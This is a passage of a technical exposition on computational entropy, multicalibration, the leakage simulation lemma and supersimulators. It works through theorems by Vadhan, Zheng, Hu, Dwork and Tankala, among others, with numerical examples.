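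## Computational entropy

The dense model theorem concerns sets of inputs that look larger, and therefore more random, than they are. Labels can also look more random than they are. In piece B of the 1,000-input example, each input determines its label, so the label has no randomness of its own. But the tests in F cannot distinguish the label from a fair coin flip, which has one bit of randomness.

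### Measuring the randomness of a label

Let X be a random input and Y its label. We now allow labels of ℓ bits, so there are L = 2^ℓ possible labels. Entropy measures the uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X. There are two common versions, both with logarithms to base 2:

- The Shannon entropy H(Y|X) is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability, given the input, of the label that occurs.
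- The average min-entropy is log(1/q), where q is the probability of guessing Y correctly from X with unlimited computing power. The best guess is the most likely label for each input, so q is the average over inputs of the largest label probability.

A fair coin flip has one bit of Shannon entropy and one bit of min-entropy. A coin that gives 1 with probability 0.9 has 0.469 bits of Shannon entropy but only 0.152 bits of min-entropy, because min-entropy depends only on how often the best guess is right, and guessing 1 is right 90% of the time.

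Suppose the labels in the 1,000-input example really were random, with probability 0.9 of a 1 on A and 0.5 on B. The best guess would be right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so the average min-entropy would be log(1/0.74), or about 0.43 bits. If we averaged the min-entropies of the two pieces instead, we would get 0.49 bits, which overstates how hard the label is to guess.

### Pseudoentropy and unpredictability

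A label Y has k bits of pseudoentropy given X if some label Z has at least k bits of entropy given X and no test in F can distinguish (X, Z) from (X, Y). We call this pseudo-average-min-entropy when we measure the entropy of Z by average min-entropy, and Shannon pseudoentropy when we measure it by Shannon entropy. The tests see both the input and the label, as the medical board does in the guessing game.

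Unpredictability limits the probability that an efficient algorithm guesses Y correctly, say to 2⁻ᵏ, but it does not require any truly random label to resemble Y.

If Y has k bits of pseudo-average-min-entropy, then it is unpredictable, meaning that no efficient algorithm A can guess Y from X with probability noticeably above 2⁻ᵏ. Any such A guesses Z correctly with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, so if it did noticeably better on Y, the test "is y equal to A(x)?" would distinguish Y from Z.

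The converse fails for long labels. Let π be a one-way permutation, a rearrangement of the n-bit strings that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Draw Y at random and let X = π(Y). An efficient guesser can find Y from X with only tiny probability. But a test can check whether π(y) = x. The pair (X, Y) always passes, so any Z that fools this test must nearly always equal Y, and therefore has almost no entropy given X. This example doesn't work for short labels, because a guesser could try all 2^ℓ labels and keep the one that passes.

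### Two equivalences

Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng proved that for short labels, pseudoentropy and hardness are equivalent. Their results, from a 2012 paper and Zheng's 2014 thesis, allow ℓ to grow in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, restate them for circuits. Leaving out small errors and changes in circuit size, they are:

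- **Guessing.** Y has at least k bits of pseudo-average-min-entropy given X exactly when every efficient algorithm guesses Y from X with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.
- **Sampling.** Y is indistinguishable from some Z with Shannon entropy at least H(Y|X) + k exactly when every efficient randomized algorithm A has KL divergence at least k from Y.

The KL divergence compares the labels that A produces with the real ones. It is the average of log(p/q) over real inputs and labels, where p is the true probability of the label given the input and q is the probability that A outputs that label on that input. It is zero if A samples from the true distribution, and infinite if A never outputs some label on an input where that label occurs.

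When k = ℓ, the first equivalence is a form of Yao's equivalence between unpredictable labels and labels that look like coin flips. When ℓ = 1, it is equivalent to Holenstein's version of the hardcore lemma, with density 2δ.

In the 1,000-input example, the best guess available to F is right with probability 0.74, so the label has about 0.43 bits of pseudo-average-min-entropy. We can take Z to be 1 with probability 0.9 on A and a fair coin flip on B. Z then has 0.6 × 0.469 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.681 bits of Shannon entropy, while the real label has none. By the second equivalence, no sampler limited to F can have a divergence noticeably below 0.681. A program that always outputs 1 is also right with probability 0.74, but its divergence is infinite because it never outputs 0.

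The second equivalence measures only the randomness that comes from limited computing power. If the labels really were drawn with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the best guess would still be right with probability 0.74, so the first equivalence would still give 0.43 bits. But an efficient sampler could match the true distribution exactly, so the gap k in the second equivalence would be zero.

Casacuberta and colleagues explain that we can also build Z from a hardcore set by replacing the labels in the set with fair coin flips and keeping the real labels elsewhere. In the example, this gives random labels on 520 inputs and fixed labels on 480. The best guess is right on 480 + 260 = 740 inputs on average, so this Z also has 0.43 bits of average min-entropy, but its Shannon entropy is only 0.52 bits rather than 0.681. A model that is optimal for one kind of entropy may therefore not be optimal for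 another.

### A fresh label for every input

A multicalibrated partition gives a short proof that unpredictability implies pseudoentropy, which is the harder direction of the first equivalence. Casacuberta and colleagues use a version of multicalibration for L labels. For each label y, it requires the usual condition on each large piece P, with "the label is y" as the target and the frequency v_y of y on P as the prediction. To define Z, we replace the real label of each input with a new one drawn from the distribution of labels on its piece.

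1. Z looks like Y. On a piece P, a test f(x, y) has an advantage equal to the absolute value of Σ E[f(x, y)(Pr[Y = y | x] − v_y) | x in P], where the sum runs over the L labels. If the multicalibration error is ε/L, each term is at most ε/L in absolute value, so the advantage is at most ε.
2. Let m_P be the frequency of the most common label on P, and η_P the share of the domain that P covers. The best guess at Z is the most common label on the input's piece, so it is right with probability Σ η_P m_P.
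3. An efficient guesser can make the same guess about Y by finding the piece and looking up its most common label. This guess is right about Y with the same probability, Σ η_P m_P. If no efficient guesser is right with probability above 2⁻ᵏ, this sum is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so Z has at least k bits of average min-entropy.

Joining the pieces is easier here than it was for hardcore distributions, because only the labels change and the inputs keep their original distribution.

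The first step does not assume that Y is hard to guess, so it also gives a local theorem for any Y. On each large piece, Y has log(1/m_P) bits of pseudo-average-min-entropy, as much as if the label were independent of the input. In the example, this is 0.152 bits on A and one bit on B.

### The cost of longer labels

With two labels, a prediction is a single number, and rounding it to multiples of ε leaves about 1/ε possible predictions. With L labels, a prediction is a list of L probabilities that add up to 1, so L − 1 of them can be chosen freely. The number of possible predictions, and hence of pieces, then grows like (C/ε)^(L − 1) for some constant C. Since L = 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the label, this number is doubly exponential in ℓ.

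The table counts the possible predictions when we round each probability to a multiple of ε/L, with ε = 0.1.

| Label length ℓ | Number of labels L | Possible predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 21 |
| 2 | 4 | 12,341 |
| 3 | 8 | About 6 × 10⁹ |
| 4 | 16 | About 2 × 10²¹ |

If ε shrinks like a power of 1/n, as is usual in cryptography, the complexity is polynomial in n only when the label length ℓ is constant. Even with ε fixed, ℓ can grow only like log log n. Vadhan and Zheng's own proofs allow ℓ to grow like log n.

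Hu and Vadhan show that O(ℓ/ε²) calls to F are enough for full multicalibration. The exponential size of their circuit comes from a lookup table with an entry for each possible prediction.

### Calibration for a few weight functions

Hu and Vadhan avoid this overhead by showing that the equivalences require much less than multicalibration. Let h be a predictor that assigns each input x a distribution h(x) over the L labels, let h_y(x) be the probability it gives to label y, and draw Z from h(x). Suppose we guess the most likely label according to h. The expected accuracy is the average over x of the largest h_y(x), which is the accuracy we would have if the label were Z instead of Y. The actual accuracy is the probability that the guess equals Y.

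Suppose that h is multiaccurate, so that Z looks like Y to the tests in F, and that the expected and actual accuracy of h agree. If no efficient guesser is right about Y with probability above 2⁻ᵏ, then the actual accuracy is at most 2⁻ᵏ, and so is the expected accuracy. This means that Z has at least k bits of average min-entropy. The proof needs calibration only for whether the label is the one with the highest predicted probability.

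For Shannon entropy, we need the average of log(1/h_y(x)) to be the same for labels drawn from Z as for real labels. Then

H(Z|X) = E[log(1/h_Z(X))] ≈ E[log(1/h_Y(X))] = H(Y|X) + KL,

where KL is the divergence of h from the real labels. The first equality is the definition of entropy, and the last follows from the definition of KL divergence. The entropy that Z adds therefore equals the divergence of h, which is at least k if every efficient sampler has divergence at least k.

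A weight function is a function of the label and the prediction, such as log(1/h_y(x)). Full calibration requires Y and Z to agree on average for every weight function, while weight-restricted calibration requires this only for a few chosen ones. The logarithm grows without bound as a predicted probability approaches zero, but mixing a small share ε of the uniform distribution into the prediction keeps it at most log(L/ε).

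The table compares three predictors for the 1,000-input example. The first two columns give their predicted probabilities of label 1.

| h on A | h on B | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy | Entropy of Z | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.681 | 0.681 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.833 | 0.713 |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.827 | 0.827 |

Suppose ε = 0.08. The second predictor fools every test, because no test has an advantage above 0.06 against it. But it is underconfident on A, so its Z has more entropy than its divergence justifies. The third predictor is calibrated, so the numbers in its row match, but its Z is not a valid model of Y because the test for A has an advantage of 0.096. The equivalences need both multiaccuracy and calibration for the relevant weight function.

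### The enhanced regularity lemma

To get both properties at once, Hu and Vadhan prove a stronger regularity lemma, in which the tests take as input x, the label and the whole predicted distribution h(x). For tests of size at most s, the lemma gives a simulator h of size O(sℓ/ε²) + 2^ℓ · poly(ℓ, 1/ε). With two labels, this is the version of the guessing game in which the board has sample access.

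The proof uses a correction loop like the one for two labels, but with multiplicative updates instead of additions and clippings. The loop keeps a score for every label on every input, starting at zero, and predicts each label with probability proportional to e raised to its score. When some test succeeds, the loop adjusts each label's score by ε times the value of the test on that label. The KL divergence of h from the real labels, measured with natural logarithms, starts at ln L or less. Ignoring rounding, each correction lowers it by at least ε²/2, so there are at most 2 ln(L)/ε² corrections. For 10-bit labels and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,400.

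The final circuit is deeper than in the ordinary regularity lemma because a test may depend on the current prediction, which results from the earlier tests. In the ordinary lemma, we can evaluate all the tests in parallel.

The lemma also has a version for uniform algorithms, which are single programs that work for all input lengths, unlike circuits, which may store different information for each length. Vadhan and Zheng had proved their equivalences in this setting too, but the multicalibration proof covered only circuits. In Hu and Vadhan's uniform version, an algorithm receives random examples and tries to output a successful test. The loop runs this algorithm until it fails, which takes polynomial time and polynomially many examples.

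### One simulator for many entropies

Because the loop can handle several weight functions at once, a single simulator can work for several kinds of entropy. Hu and Vadhan allow any entropy given by a concave function of the predicted distribution, as long as the matching weight function is bounded and a small circuit can compute it. Each such entropy has its own Bregman divergence, a measure of distance that plays the role of KL divergence. Zheng had proved separate equivalences for many of these entropies, but his proof required the concave function to be smooth, which ruled out average min-entropy.

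One example uses the collision probability, the chance that two independent labels drawn for the same input are equal. The matching divergence is the squared distance between the true and predicted distributions. In the 1,000-input example, the real labels have collision probability 1 because each input has a fixed label. Labels drawn from the first predictor in the table have collision probability 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.692. The difference, 0.308, equals the average squared distance between the predicted distributions and the real labels.

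The simulator is nearly optimal both as a high-entropy substitute for Y and as an efficient predictor of Y. No other simulator that fools somewhat larger tests has noticeably more entropy, and no smaller predictor has noticeably lower divergence from Y. Both hold for all the chosen entropies at once.

Gopalan and colleagues give an exact characterization that involves no change of circuit size. For Shannon entropy, the largest entropy of any Z that is (F, ε)-indistinguishable from Y equals the lowest value of

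E[loss of c] + ε Σ |λᵢ|

over all linear combinations c = Σ λᵢfᵢ of tests. The loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability of the real label when we use c to set the scores of the labels, as in the loop. This is the logistic loss from machine learning, and the result comes from a method called MaxEnt, used in language processing since the 1990s.

One direction is easy to prove. If the labels came from Z, no predictor could have an average loss below the entropy of Z. Replacing Z with Y changes the loss of c by at most ε Σ |λᵢ|, because the loss is a function of the input alone, minus a combination of tests. The entropy of Z is therefore at most the loss of c on the real labels plus this penalty. In the 1,000-input example, the best c gives label 1 a score of ln 9 on A and 0 on B, which gives predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 and a loss of 0.681. Masking channels, from the section on multicalibrated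 hardcore sets, address hardness differently, by adding noise until the labels look uniform.

### Why full calibration is expensive

With two labels, adding full calibration to multiaccuracy increases the circuit size only a little. With L labels, Hu and Vadhan prove that achieving both can require a circuit of size exponential in L, even if F contains only one simple test. Since multicalibration is stronger, the doubly exponential dependence of circuit size on ℓ is unavoidable for it too.

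Their construction assigns a set of labels S_x to each input x. The number of inputs is exponential in L, and any two of the sets overlap only slightly. The construction splits each set into two halves and tosses a coin once for each input to decide which half its real labels come from. The only test checks whether the label belongs to S_x.

A predictor that ignores the coins can pass this test by predicting the uniform distribution on S_x, but it is not calibrated. The prediction determines the set, and therefore the input, so a weight function with a table of all the coins can check whether the label lies in the wrong half. Labels drawn from the predictor lie there half the time, but real labels never do. Hu and Vadhan show that a calibrated and multiaccurate predictor must put at least 60 per cent of its probability, on average, on the correct halves.

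If we fix a predictor and then toss the coins, it puts at most half its probability on the correct halves on average. The chance that it puts at least 60 per cent there is exponentially small in the number of inputs. As with the random tables in the first section, there are too few small circuits for one to reach 60 per cent on every outcome of the tosses, even if we choose the circuit after seeing the outcome. So for some outcome, a predictor that reaches 60 per cent needs a circuit of size exponential in L. This does not contradict the polynomial bound for weight-restricted calibration, which assumes that small circuits can compute the weight functions.

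### Uses in cryptography

By the first equivalence, a short secret that an adversary can guess with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ looks to that adversary like a secret with k bits of min-entropy. We can therefore apply a randomness extractor, a function that turns any source with enough min-entropy into nearly uniform bits. Impagliazzo and McGuire mention a related use, measuring how much randomness seems to remain in a cryptographic key after part of it has leaked.

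Vadhan and Zheng used the second equivalence to build pseudorandom generators from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The original construction, by Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby, relied on hardcore bits, which are bits about the input that look random to anyone who sees only the output. The newer construction is simpler because it obtains pseudoentropy directly from the difficulty of inverting the function.

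Let f be a one-way function and x a random n-bit seed. Suppose an efficient sampler sees f(x) and tries to produce a string distributed like x. We can check its answer by applying f and comparing the result with f(x), a check the real seed always passes. If the sampler passes with probability q, its KL divergence from the real seed is at least log(1/q). So if no efficient algorithm can invert f more than once in a million attempts, the divergence is at least log(10⁶), or about 20 bits.

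The one-way permutation showed that the seed is too long for the equivalence to apply to it as a whole, so Vadhan and Zheng reveal it one bit at a time. Each bit is a label of length 1, and its input consists of f(x) and the earlier bits. The divergences for the individual bits add up to the divergence for the whole seed, which is at least 20 bits. By the second equivalence, f(x) and the bits of x, revealed in this order, seem to contain about 20 bits more entropy than the n bits they actually contain. The generator combines many independent seeds and extracts this surplus, so its output is longer than those seeds.

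## How large a simulator must be

Most applications of the regularity lemma incur a loss because the simulator is larger than the tests it fools. In the hardcore lemma, for example, we must assume that g is hard for circuits large enough to compute h, but the resulting set is hardcore only for single tests. A smaller simulator would reduce this loss.

Let the inputs be n-bit strings, and let F contain all circuits with at most s gates. Define s′ as the smallest size such that every target g has a simulator with at most s′ gates that fools all of F with error ε. The regularity lemma shows that O(s/ε²) gates are enough. For tests with a million gates and ε = 0.001, the correction loop gives a simulator of about 250 billion gates. Because s′ must be large enough for the worst g, many gates may be needed even though some targets, such as a typical function whose values are chosen by coin flips,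 have tiny simulators.

### Targets that defeat small simulators

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan gave two examples of targets without small simulators. In both, we fix the simulator's size s′ first and then choose g. One example uses the hash functions mentioned in earlier sections:

1. The number of circuits with at most s′ gates is about 2 to the power s′ log s′, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Let k be a suitable multiple of s′ log s′.
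2. Treat n-bit strings as elements of a finite field, so that we can add and multiply them. Pick a random polynomial of degree below k, and let g(x) be the first bit of its value at x. On any k inputs, the labels are then independent fair coin flips.
3. This much independence makes it extremely unlikely that a given circuit of size s′ has correlation above 1/10 with g. Even when we add up these chances over all circuits of size s′, the total is below 1. So for some choice of polynomial, no circuit of size s′ has correlation above 1/10 with g.
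4. Evaluating the polynomial takes about k multiplications, so a circuit with about ns′ gates computes g, up to logarithmic factors.

Let F contain g and 1 − g, and suppose h has at most s′ gates. If h fooled both tests, its average distance from g would be at most 2ε. But a correlation of at most 1/10 makes that distance at least 0.45, so h cannot fool both tests when ε is below 0.225. In general, a simulator for all tests of size s therefore needs at least about s/n gates.

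The other example takes g to be a randomness extractor like the one in the section on the dense model theorem. It outputs a nearly fair bit on every high-entropy distribution that circuits of size s′ can sample, although a circuit only polynomially larger than s′ can compute it. Any small simulator h gives us such a distribution, because we can draw a random x and keep it with probability h(x). The labels are nearly fair on both the strings we keep and the strings we reject. So h is again almost uncorrelated with g, and a test that computes g distinguishes the two.

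Neither example explains the factor of 1/ε² in the regularity lemma.

### Where the factor 1/ε² comes from

*On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* (Chen, Chung and Liao, 2018) proved that every black-box simulator must make on the order of 1/ε² calls to F. A black-box simulator can run the tests and compute with their answers, but it cannot use their internal structure.

An example with noisy copies of g shows why so many calls may be necessary. Let g be a table of fair coin flips, too large for h to store. Let F contain a huge number of tests, each equal to g(x) with probability 1/2 + 4ε, independently for every input and every test. If h has the same average as g, then a test f that h does not call has advantage 4ε times the average distance between g and h. To fool f, h must therefore be within 1/4 of g on average, which means predicting three labels out of four correctly. But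 h gets all its information about g from the tests it calls, and each is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. When ε = 0.01, each test is right 54 per cent of the time, and h needs a majority vote of about 70 tests. When ε = 0.001, it needs about 7,100.

The proof by Chen and colleagues also assumes that, on input x, the simulator runs tests only on x. All known constructions work this way. In the thesis *Computational Notions of Entropy* (2019), Chen remarks that running tests on other inputs does not seem to help, but leaves proving this as an open problem.

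The same bound holds for all circuits, including those that are not black-box simulators because they contain no complete copy of any test. It follows from a theorem of Blanc and colleagues on the hardcore lemma. They proved that for every ε and every large enough s, some function g is 0.01-hard for circuits of size s but has no hardcore set of constant density for circuits of size O(ε²s). Suppose g had a simulator h with slightly fewer than s gates that fooled those smaller circuits with an error of a small constant times ε. The weighting |g − h| would then give a hardcore set of constant density, contradicting the theorem. So for this g, fooling tests of size t takes on the order of t/ε² gates.

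### Simulating leaked bits

Cryptographers need simulators for labels of more than one bit. For example, an attacker who measures a chip's power consumption may learn a few bits about the secrets inside it. Let X be what the attacker can see without the leak, and let A be the ℓ leaked bits, which may depend on X in an arbitrarily complicated way. Jetchev and Pietrzak's *How to Fake Auxiliary Input* (2014) proved the leakage simulation lemma, which states that there is an efficient randomized function h such that no test in F can distinguish (X, A) from (X, h(X)). Since the attacker could have run h without the leak, the leak helps no more than the computing power needed to run h. With ℓ = 1, the lemma implies the regularity lemma.

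The size of h now also has a factor of 2^ℓ. We can build h with the multiplicative correction loop from the previous section, which keeps a score for every label and therefore runs each test on all 2^ℓ labels. The bound we quoted there from Hu and Vadhan has no such factor because its s must be large enough to compute a test's values on all labels. Chen and colleagues truncate the scores to limit the computation needed for arithmetic, and get a simulator about 2^ℓ/ε² times as large as the tests, up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound for black-box simulators is of the same order.

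Jetchev and Pietrzak point out that a factor of 2^ℓ is unavoidable under a plausible assumption about ciphers. Let X be a message together with its encryption, and let A be the first ℓ bits of the key. Suppose the best way to find the key is to try all possible keys, which takes T steps. A test that receives the first ℓ bits can try every way of completing them in T/2^ℓ steps, and accept if one of the resulting keys fits. The test always accepts the real bits, so h must nearly always output bits that the test accepts. We could then find the key by running h and completing its output. So h must take nearly T steps, about 2^ℓ times as many as the test, or about 1,000 times as many for ℓ = 10.

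Jetchev and Pietrzak gave a factor of 2^(3ℓ)/ε² for the simulator's size, but Chen reports that Maciej Skórski found flaws in the analysis, and lists the factor as 2^(4ℓ)/ε⁴. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) gave a factor of 2^(5ℓ)/ε², reducing the power of 1/ε from four to two. In its example, with one leaked bit, a 256-bit input and ε = 2⁻⁶⁰, the earlier bounds exceed 2²⁵⁶ gates, which is more than any function on 256 bits needs, so they are trivial.

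The power of 2^ℓ matters too. Jetchev and Pietrzak used their lemma to prove that a stream cipher, which stretches a short key into a long sequence of random-looking blocks, is secure even if ℓ bits leak in every round. The proof replaces the real leak with a simulated one in each round, and each replacement takes as much computation as running the simulator. Chen calculates the result for a 16-round cipher based on AES-256, allowing an attacker an advantage of at most 2⁻⁴⁰. If the simulator's size factor is 2^(aℓ)/ε², the proof covers attackers with up to about 2⁸⁴/2^((a + 1)ℓ) gates.

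| Cost factor of the simulator | 5 leaked bits | 10 leaked bits | 20 leaked bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(5ℓ)/ε² | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁴ | None |
| 2^(3ℓ)/ε² | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁴⁴ | 2⁴ |
| 2^ℓ/ε² | 2⁷⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁴⁴ |

A guarantee against attackers with 2²⁴ gates (about 17 million) has little value, because they pose little threat. With a factor of 1/ε⁴, the proof covers no attackers.

The lemma also implies that if X has k bits of computational min-entropy, it still has at least k − ℓ bits after ℓ bits leak, but only against smaller tests.

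### Supersimulators

In every lower bound on circuit size above, we chose g with the simulator's size in mind. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, showed that the picture changes if we choose g first. Compare three statements, where k is a constant such as 2 or 100:

- For every size s and every g, some h of size O(s/ε²) fools all tests of size s. This is the regularity lemma.
- For every size s and every g, some h of size s fools all tests of size sᵏ. This is false, because of the hash functions.
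- For every g, there is a size s, between n and some limit S, at which some h of size s fools all tests of size sᵏ. The limit S depends on n, k and ε, but not on g. This is true, and Dwork and Tankala call such an h a supersimulator.

The hash functions do not contradict the last statement. A fixed g of this kind has no simulator of size s′, but a circuit with about ns′ gates computes it exactly, so no test can distinguish that circuit from g. The example shows only that size s′ is too small. The last statement also applies to functions g that no circuit of reasonable size can approximate.

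The proof uses the correction loop from the regularity lemma, with a class of tests that grows along with h. We start with the size limit s = n. Whenever some test of size at most sᵏ has an advantage above ε, we use it to correct h and raise the limit to s + sᵏ, plus a few gates for the arithmetic, so that the new h fits. Each correction lowers the squared error by more than ε², however large the test is, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) corrections. The limits grow roughly from n to nᵏ, then to n to the power k², and so on, so the last is at most about n to the power k^(1/(4ε²)). This bound does not depend on g.

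Failures can occur anywhere in this sequence, but there can't be many of them. If the predictor of size s with the lowest squared error fails to fool some test of size sᵏ, then a predictor of size about sᵏ has a squared error at least ε² lower. With ε = 0.1, this can happen at most 25 times, so at least 75 of the first 100 sizes in the sequence work. Dwork and Tankala compare this with a 2024 result that minimizing squared error over all neural networks of a given size gives a multicalibrated predictor, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes.

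*Outcome Indistinguishability* already contained supersimulators implicitly, in the code-access version of the guessing game, where the board must be larger than h. According to Dwork and Tankala, a related result appeared earlier, in a 2018 paper on how two parties can agree on a secret key. Graph theorists have also used a growing class of tests to prove Szemerédi's regularity lemma.

A test slightly larger than h can compute h(x) and use its remaining gates to check whether h is calibrated. If it can also run one function from F, it can check h against that function on each set of inputs with the same prediction. A supersimulator fools these tests, so after rounding it is multicalibrated, with an error that is some power of ε.

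We can also use a supersimulator to prove the hardcore lemma. Given g, we apply the last of the three statements with allowed error εδ. If g is δ-hard for circuits slightly larger than s, the weighting |g − h| has density at least δ and is hardcore for tests of size sᵏ. For this s, the hardcore set is hard for much larger circuits than those in the assumption. The theorem of Blanc and colleagues does not rule this out, because the function g in their theorem depends on s.

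### What the limit on the size is worth

For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala state that s lies between n and n^(10³⁰⁰). Our count of corrections gives a smaller exponent, about 100²⁵ = 10⁵⁰, but the bound is still too large to be useful for any actual input. Every function on n bits has a circuit with at most about 2ⁿ/n gates, so an upper bound on s is informative only if it is below that. With the exponent 10³⁰⁰, this requires inputs more than 10³⁰⁰ bits long. For shorter inputs, the statement is trivially true because we can take h = g.

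The theorem is meaningful asymptotically because the exponent does not depend on n, which makes the limit polynomial in n. So even if the circuits needed to approximate g grow in size faster than any polynomial, g has simulators of polynomial size that fool polynomially larger tests.

The limit is so large because we required h to fool tests of size s¹⁰⁰. If we require less, the same proof gives smaller limits. The table assumes 100-bit inputs, ε = 0.1 and an initial size limit of a million gates, and ignores the arithmetic. For comparison, no function on 100 bits needs more than about 10²⁸ gates.

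| Tests that h must fool | Upper limit on the size of h |
|---|---|
| As large as h | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Twice as large as h | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ten times as large as h | 10³² |
| Of size s² | 10 to the power 200 million |

The first two rows are informative and the last two are not. Allowing a larger error greatly lowers the bound on the simulator's size. With ε = 0.2, there can be at most six corrections, so every g on 100 bits has a simulator of between one million and 729 million gates that fools tests twice its own size.

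### Testing properties from few samples

Dwork and Tankala's 2026 paper uses supersimulators to study property testing. A property is a set of functions that label each string 0 or 1, such as the functions for which label 1 is equally common among strings that start with 0 and strings that start with 1. A tester receives m random strings with their labels. It must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the function has the property, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if more than a fraction ε of the labels would have to change for the function to have the property.

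In the example, the tester only has to estimate two averages. Eric Blais and Yuichi Yoshida proved in 2019 that for every property testable from a fixed number of samples, whatever the length of the strings, the inputs can be partitioned into a bounded number of pieces so that the property depends only on the average label in each piece, up to changing a fraction ε of the labels. But finding the piece that contains a given input may take an exponentially large circuit, even if the tester is small.

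Dwork and Tankala showed that if the tester has size s, we can choose the partition so that a circuit of size 2^(O(m)) · s finds the piece. Conversely, if a property depends only on the averages on a few pieces that a small circuit can find, then a small circuit can test it from few samples. The number of pieces may be doubly exponential in m, so the result is mainly useful when m is very small.

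The proof first replaces the function that supplies the labels by a simulator h, which must fool every test that we get by fixing all but one of the tester's samples. We can then swap the real labels for simulated ones, one sample at a time, without much effect on the tester's output. Next, the proof replaces the tester T by a simulator T′, a clipped sum of simple tests that each check whether all m labels agree with some simple function. The partition comes from these simple functions.

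Each simulator must fool tests built from the other. The function h must fool tests built from T′, so in general it is larger than T′. But T′ must also fool tests built from h, which are larger than T′. The regularity lemma cannot provide such a T′, but the supersimulator theorem can. The target is now the tester T, and the size of T′ may depend on T. The tests need to be only moderately larger than T′, so the size stays at 2^(O(m)) · s instead of growing to something like n^(10³⁰⁰).

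### Telling two distributions apart

Suppose we receive k independent samples, either all from a distribution D₀ or all from a distribution D₁. How many do we need to tell which? Without limits on computing power, the answer depends on the Hellinger distance d, defined by

d² = 1 − Σ √(D₀(x)D₁(x)),

where the sum runs over all inputs x. To get a constant advantage, we need on the order of 1/d² samples. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, this is on the order of 10,000 samples. A cruder argument, which multiplies the advantage of a single toss by the number of tosses, shows only that we need on the order of 100.

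A bounded test may need many more samples than an unbounded one. In the 1,000-input example, let D₁ be uniform on the 740 inputs with label 1 and D₀ uniform on the 260 inputs with label 0. The two distributions have no inputs in common, so an unbounded test needs only one sample. But the tests in F can detect only which piece a sample comes from. A sample lies in A with probability 0.73 under D₁ and 0.23 under D₀, so such a test has advantage 0.5 with one sample. With five samples, guessing D₁ if at least three lie in A raises the advantage to 0.79. For tests in F, distinguishing D₁ from D₀ is equivalent to distinguishing two coins with these biases, for which 1/d² is about 7.5.

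Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2025), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions Through Multicalibration*, proved that every pair of distributions D₀ and D₁ has a pair of stand-ins, each indistinguishable from its original by tests of size s. A bounded test needs about as many samples to tell D₀ from D₁ as an unbounded test needs to tell the stand-ins apart.

To build the stand-ins, we toss a fair coin for the label and draw x from D₀ or D₁ accordingly. As in the proof of the dense model theorem, the target g(x) is the probability that x came from D₁. We take a multicalibrated predictor h for this target and draw new labels from h(x). The stand-ins are the distributions of x given new label 0 and given new label 1. Within each piece, the two stand-ins are identical, so the best test only has to find the piece containing each sample, look up the ratio of that piece's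 probabilities under the two stand-ins, and multiply these ratios. Each real distribution gives every piece the same probability as its stand-in does, so the test works equally well on D₀ and D₁.

This test has to compute h for each of the k samples, so it is larger than the tests that the stand-ins fool. A test of size s has an advantage on the real samples at most 2kε above the best possible advantage on the stand-ins. The test that comes within 2kε of that best possible advantage on the real samples has size O(sk/ε⁶) plus a polynomial in k/ε. Because these sizes differ, the theorem does not determine exactly what a test of a given size can do.

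Dwork and Tankala narrowed this gap by replacing multicalibration with calibrated multiaccuracy, which is easier to achieve. Their test compares the product of the predictions h(x) over all k samples with the product of 1 − h(x). The test uses only the predictions, so calibration is enough to guarantee that it works on the real distributions. This reduces the factor of 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε². With ten samples and ε = 0.001, the factor falls from 10¹⁸ to 10⁶. If we want to keep D₀ and replace only D₁, it falls from 1/ε¹² to 1/ε⁴.

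A supersimulator closes the gap. We choose h to fool tests about k times its own size, which are large enough to run h on all k samples. The upper and lower limits on the advantage then apply to tests of the same size s′. This size depends on the two distributions and lies between s and k^(O(1/ε²)) · s. For ten samples and ε = 0.001, the upper end is s times a number with on the order of a million digits. The bound with 1/ε² is therefore more useful for any particular pair of distributions, even though it leaves a gap.

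## Learning a multicalibrated predictor from data

So far we have measured the complexity of a predictor by the size of the circuit that computes it. If we know g only through labelled examples, we also need enough examples to identify a good predictor and enough computing time to find it. The number of examples can be manageable even when the computing time is not. Suppose F contains all circuits with up to a million gates and the allowed error is 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a few billion examples are enough to identify a multicalibrated predictor. But the methods that need so few examples go through the tests in F one by one, which is impossible for a class this large.

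### Measuring the error

Results on the number of examples express the multicalibration error of a predictor h as a single number, the largest value over all f in F of

Σ |E[f(x) · 1[h(x) = v] · (g(x) − v)]|,

where the sum runs over all predictions v, and 1[h(x) = v] equals 1 on the inputs with prediction v and 0 elsewhere. This is the ordinary form of multicalibration, in which one test has to serve for every piece. Each piece counts in proportion to its size, so small pieces need no exemption. If F contains only the constant 1, the sum is the calibration error, which machine learning researchers call the expected calibration error.

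In the earlier example of 400 people, half of them in a group S, the predictions in S were a total of 20 too low where the prediction was 0.3 and a total of 20 too high where it was 0.7. These errors cancel for multiaccuracy, but here we add their absolute values, which gives 40/400, or 0.1.

### Why ε⁻³ examples are enough

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) determined how many examples a learner needs to reduce this error to ε. If the number of groups in F can grow as a fixed power of 1/ε, about ε⁻³ examples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. Calibration alone takes about ε⁻². For ε = 0.01, that is about a million examples compared with 10,000.

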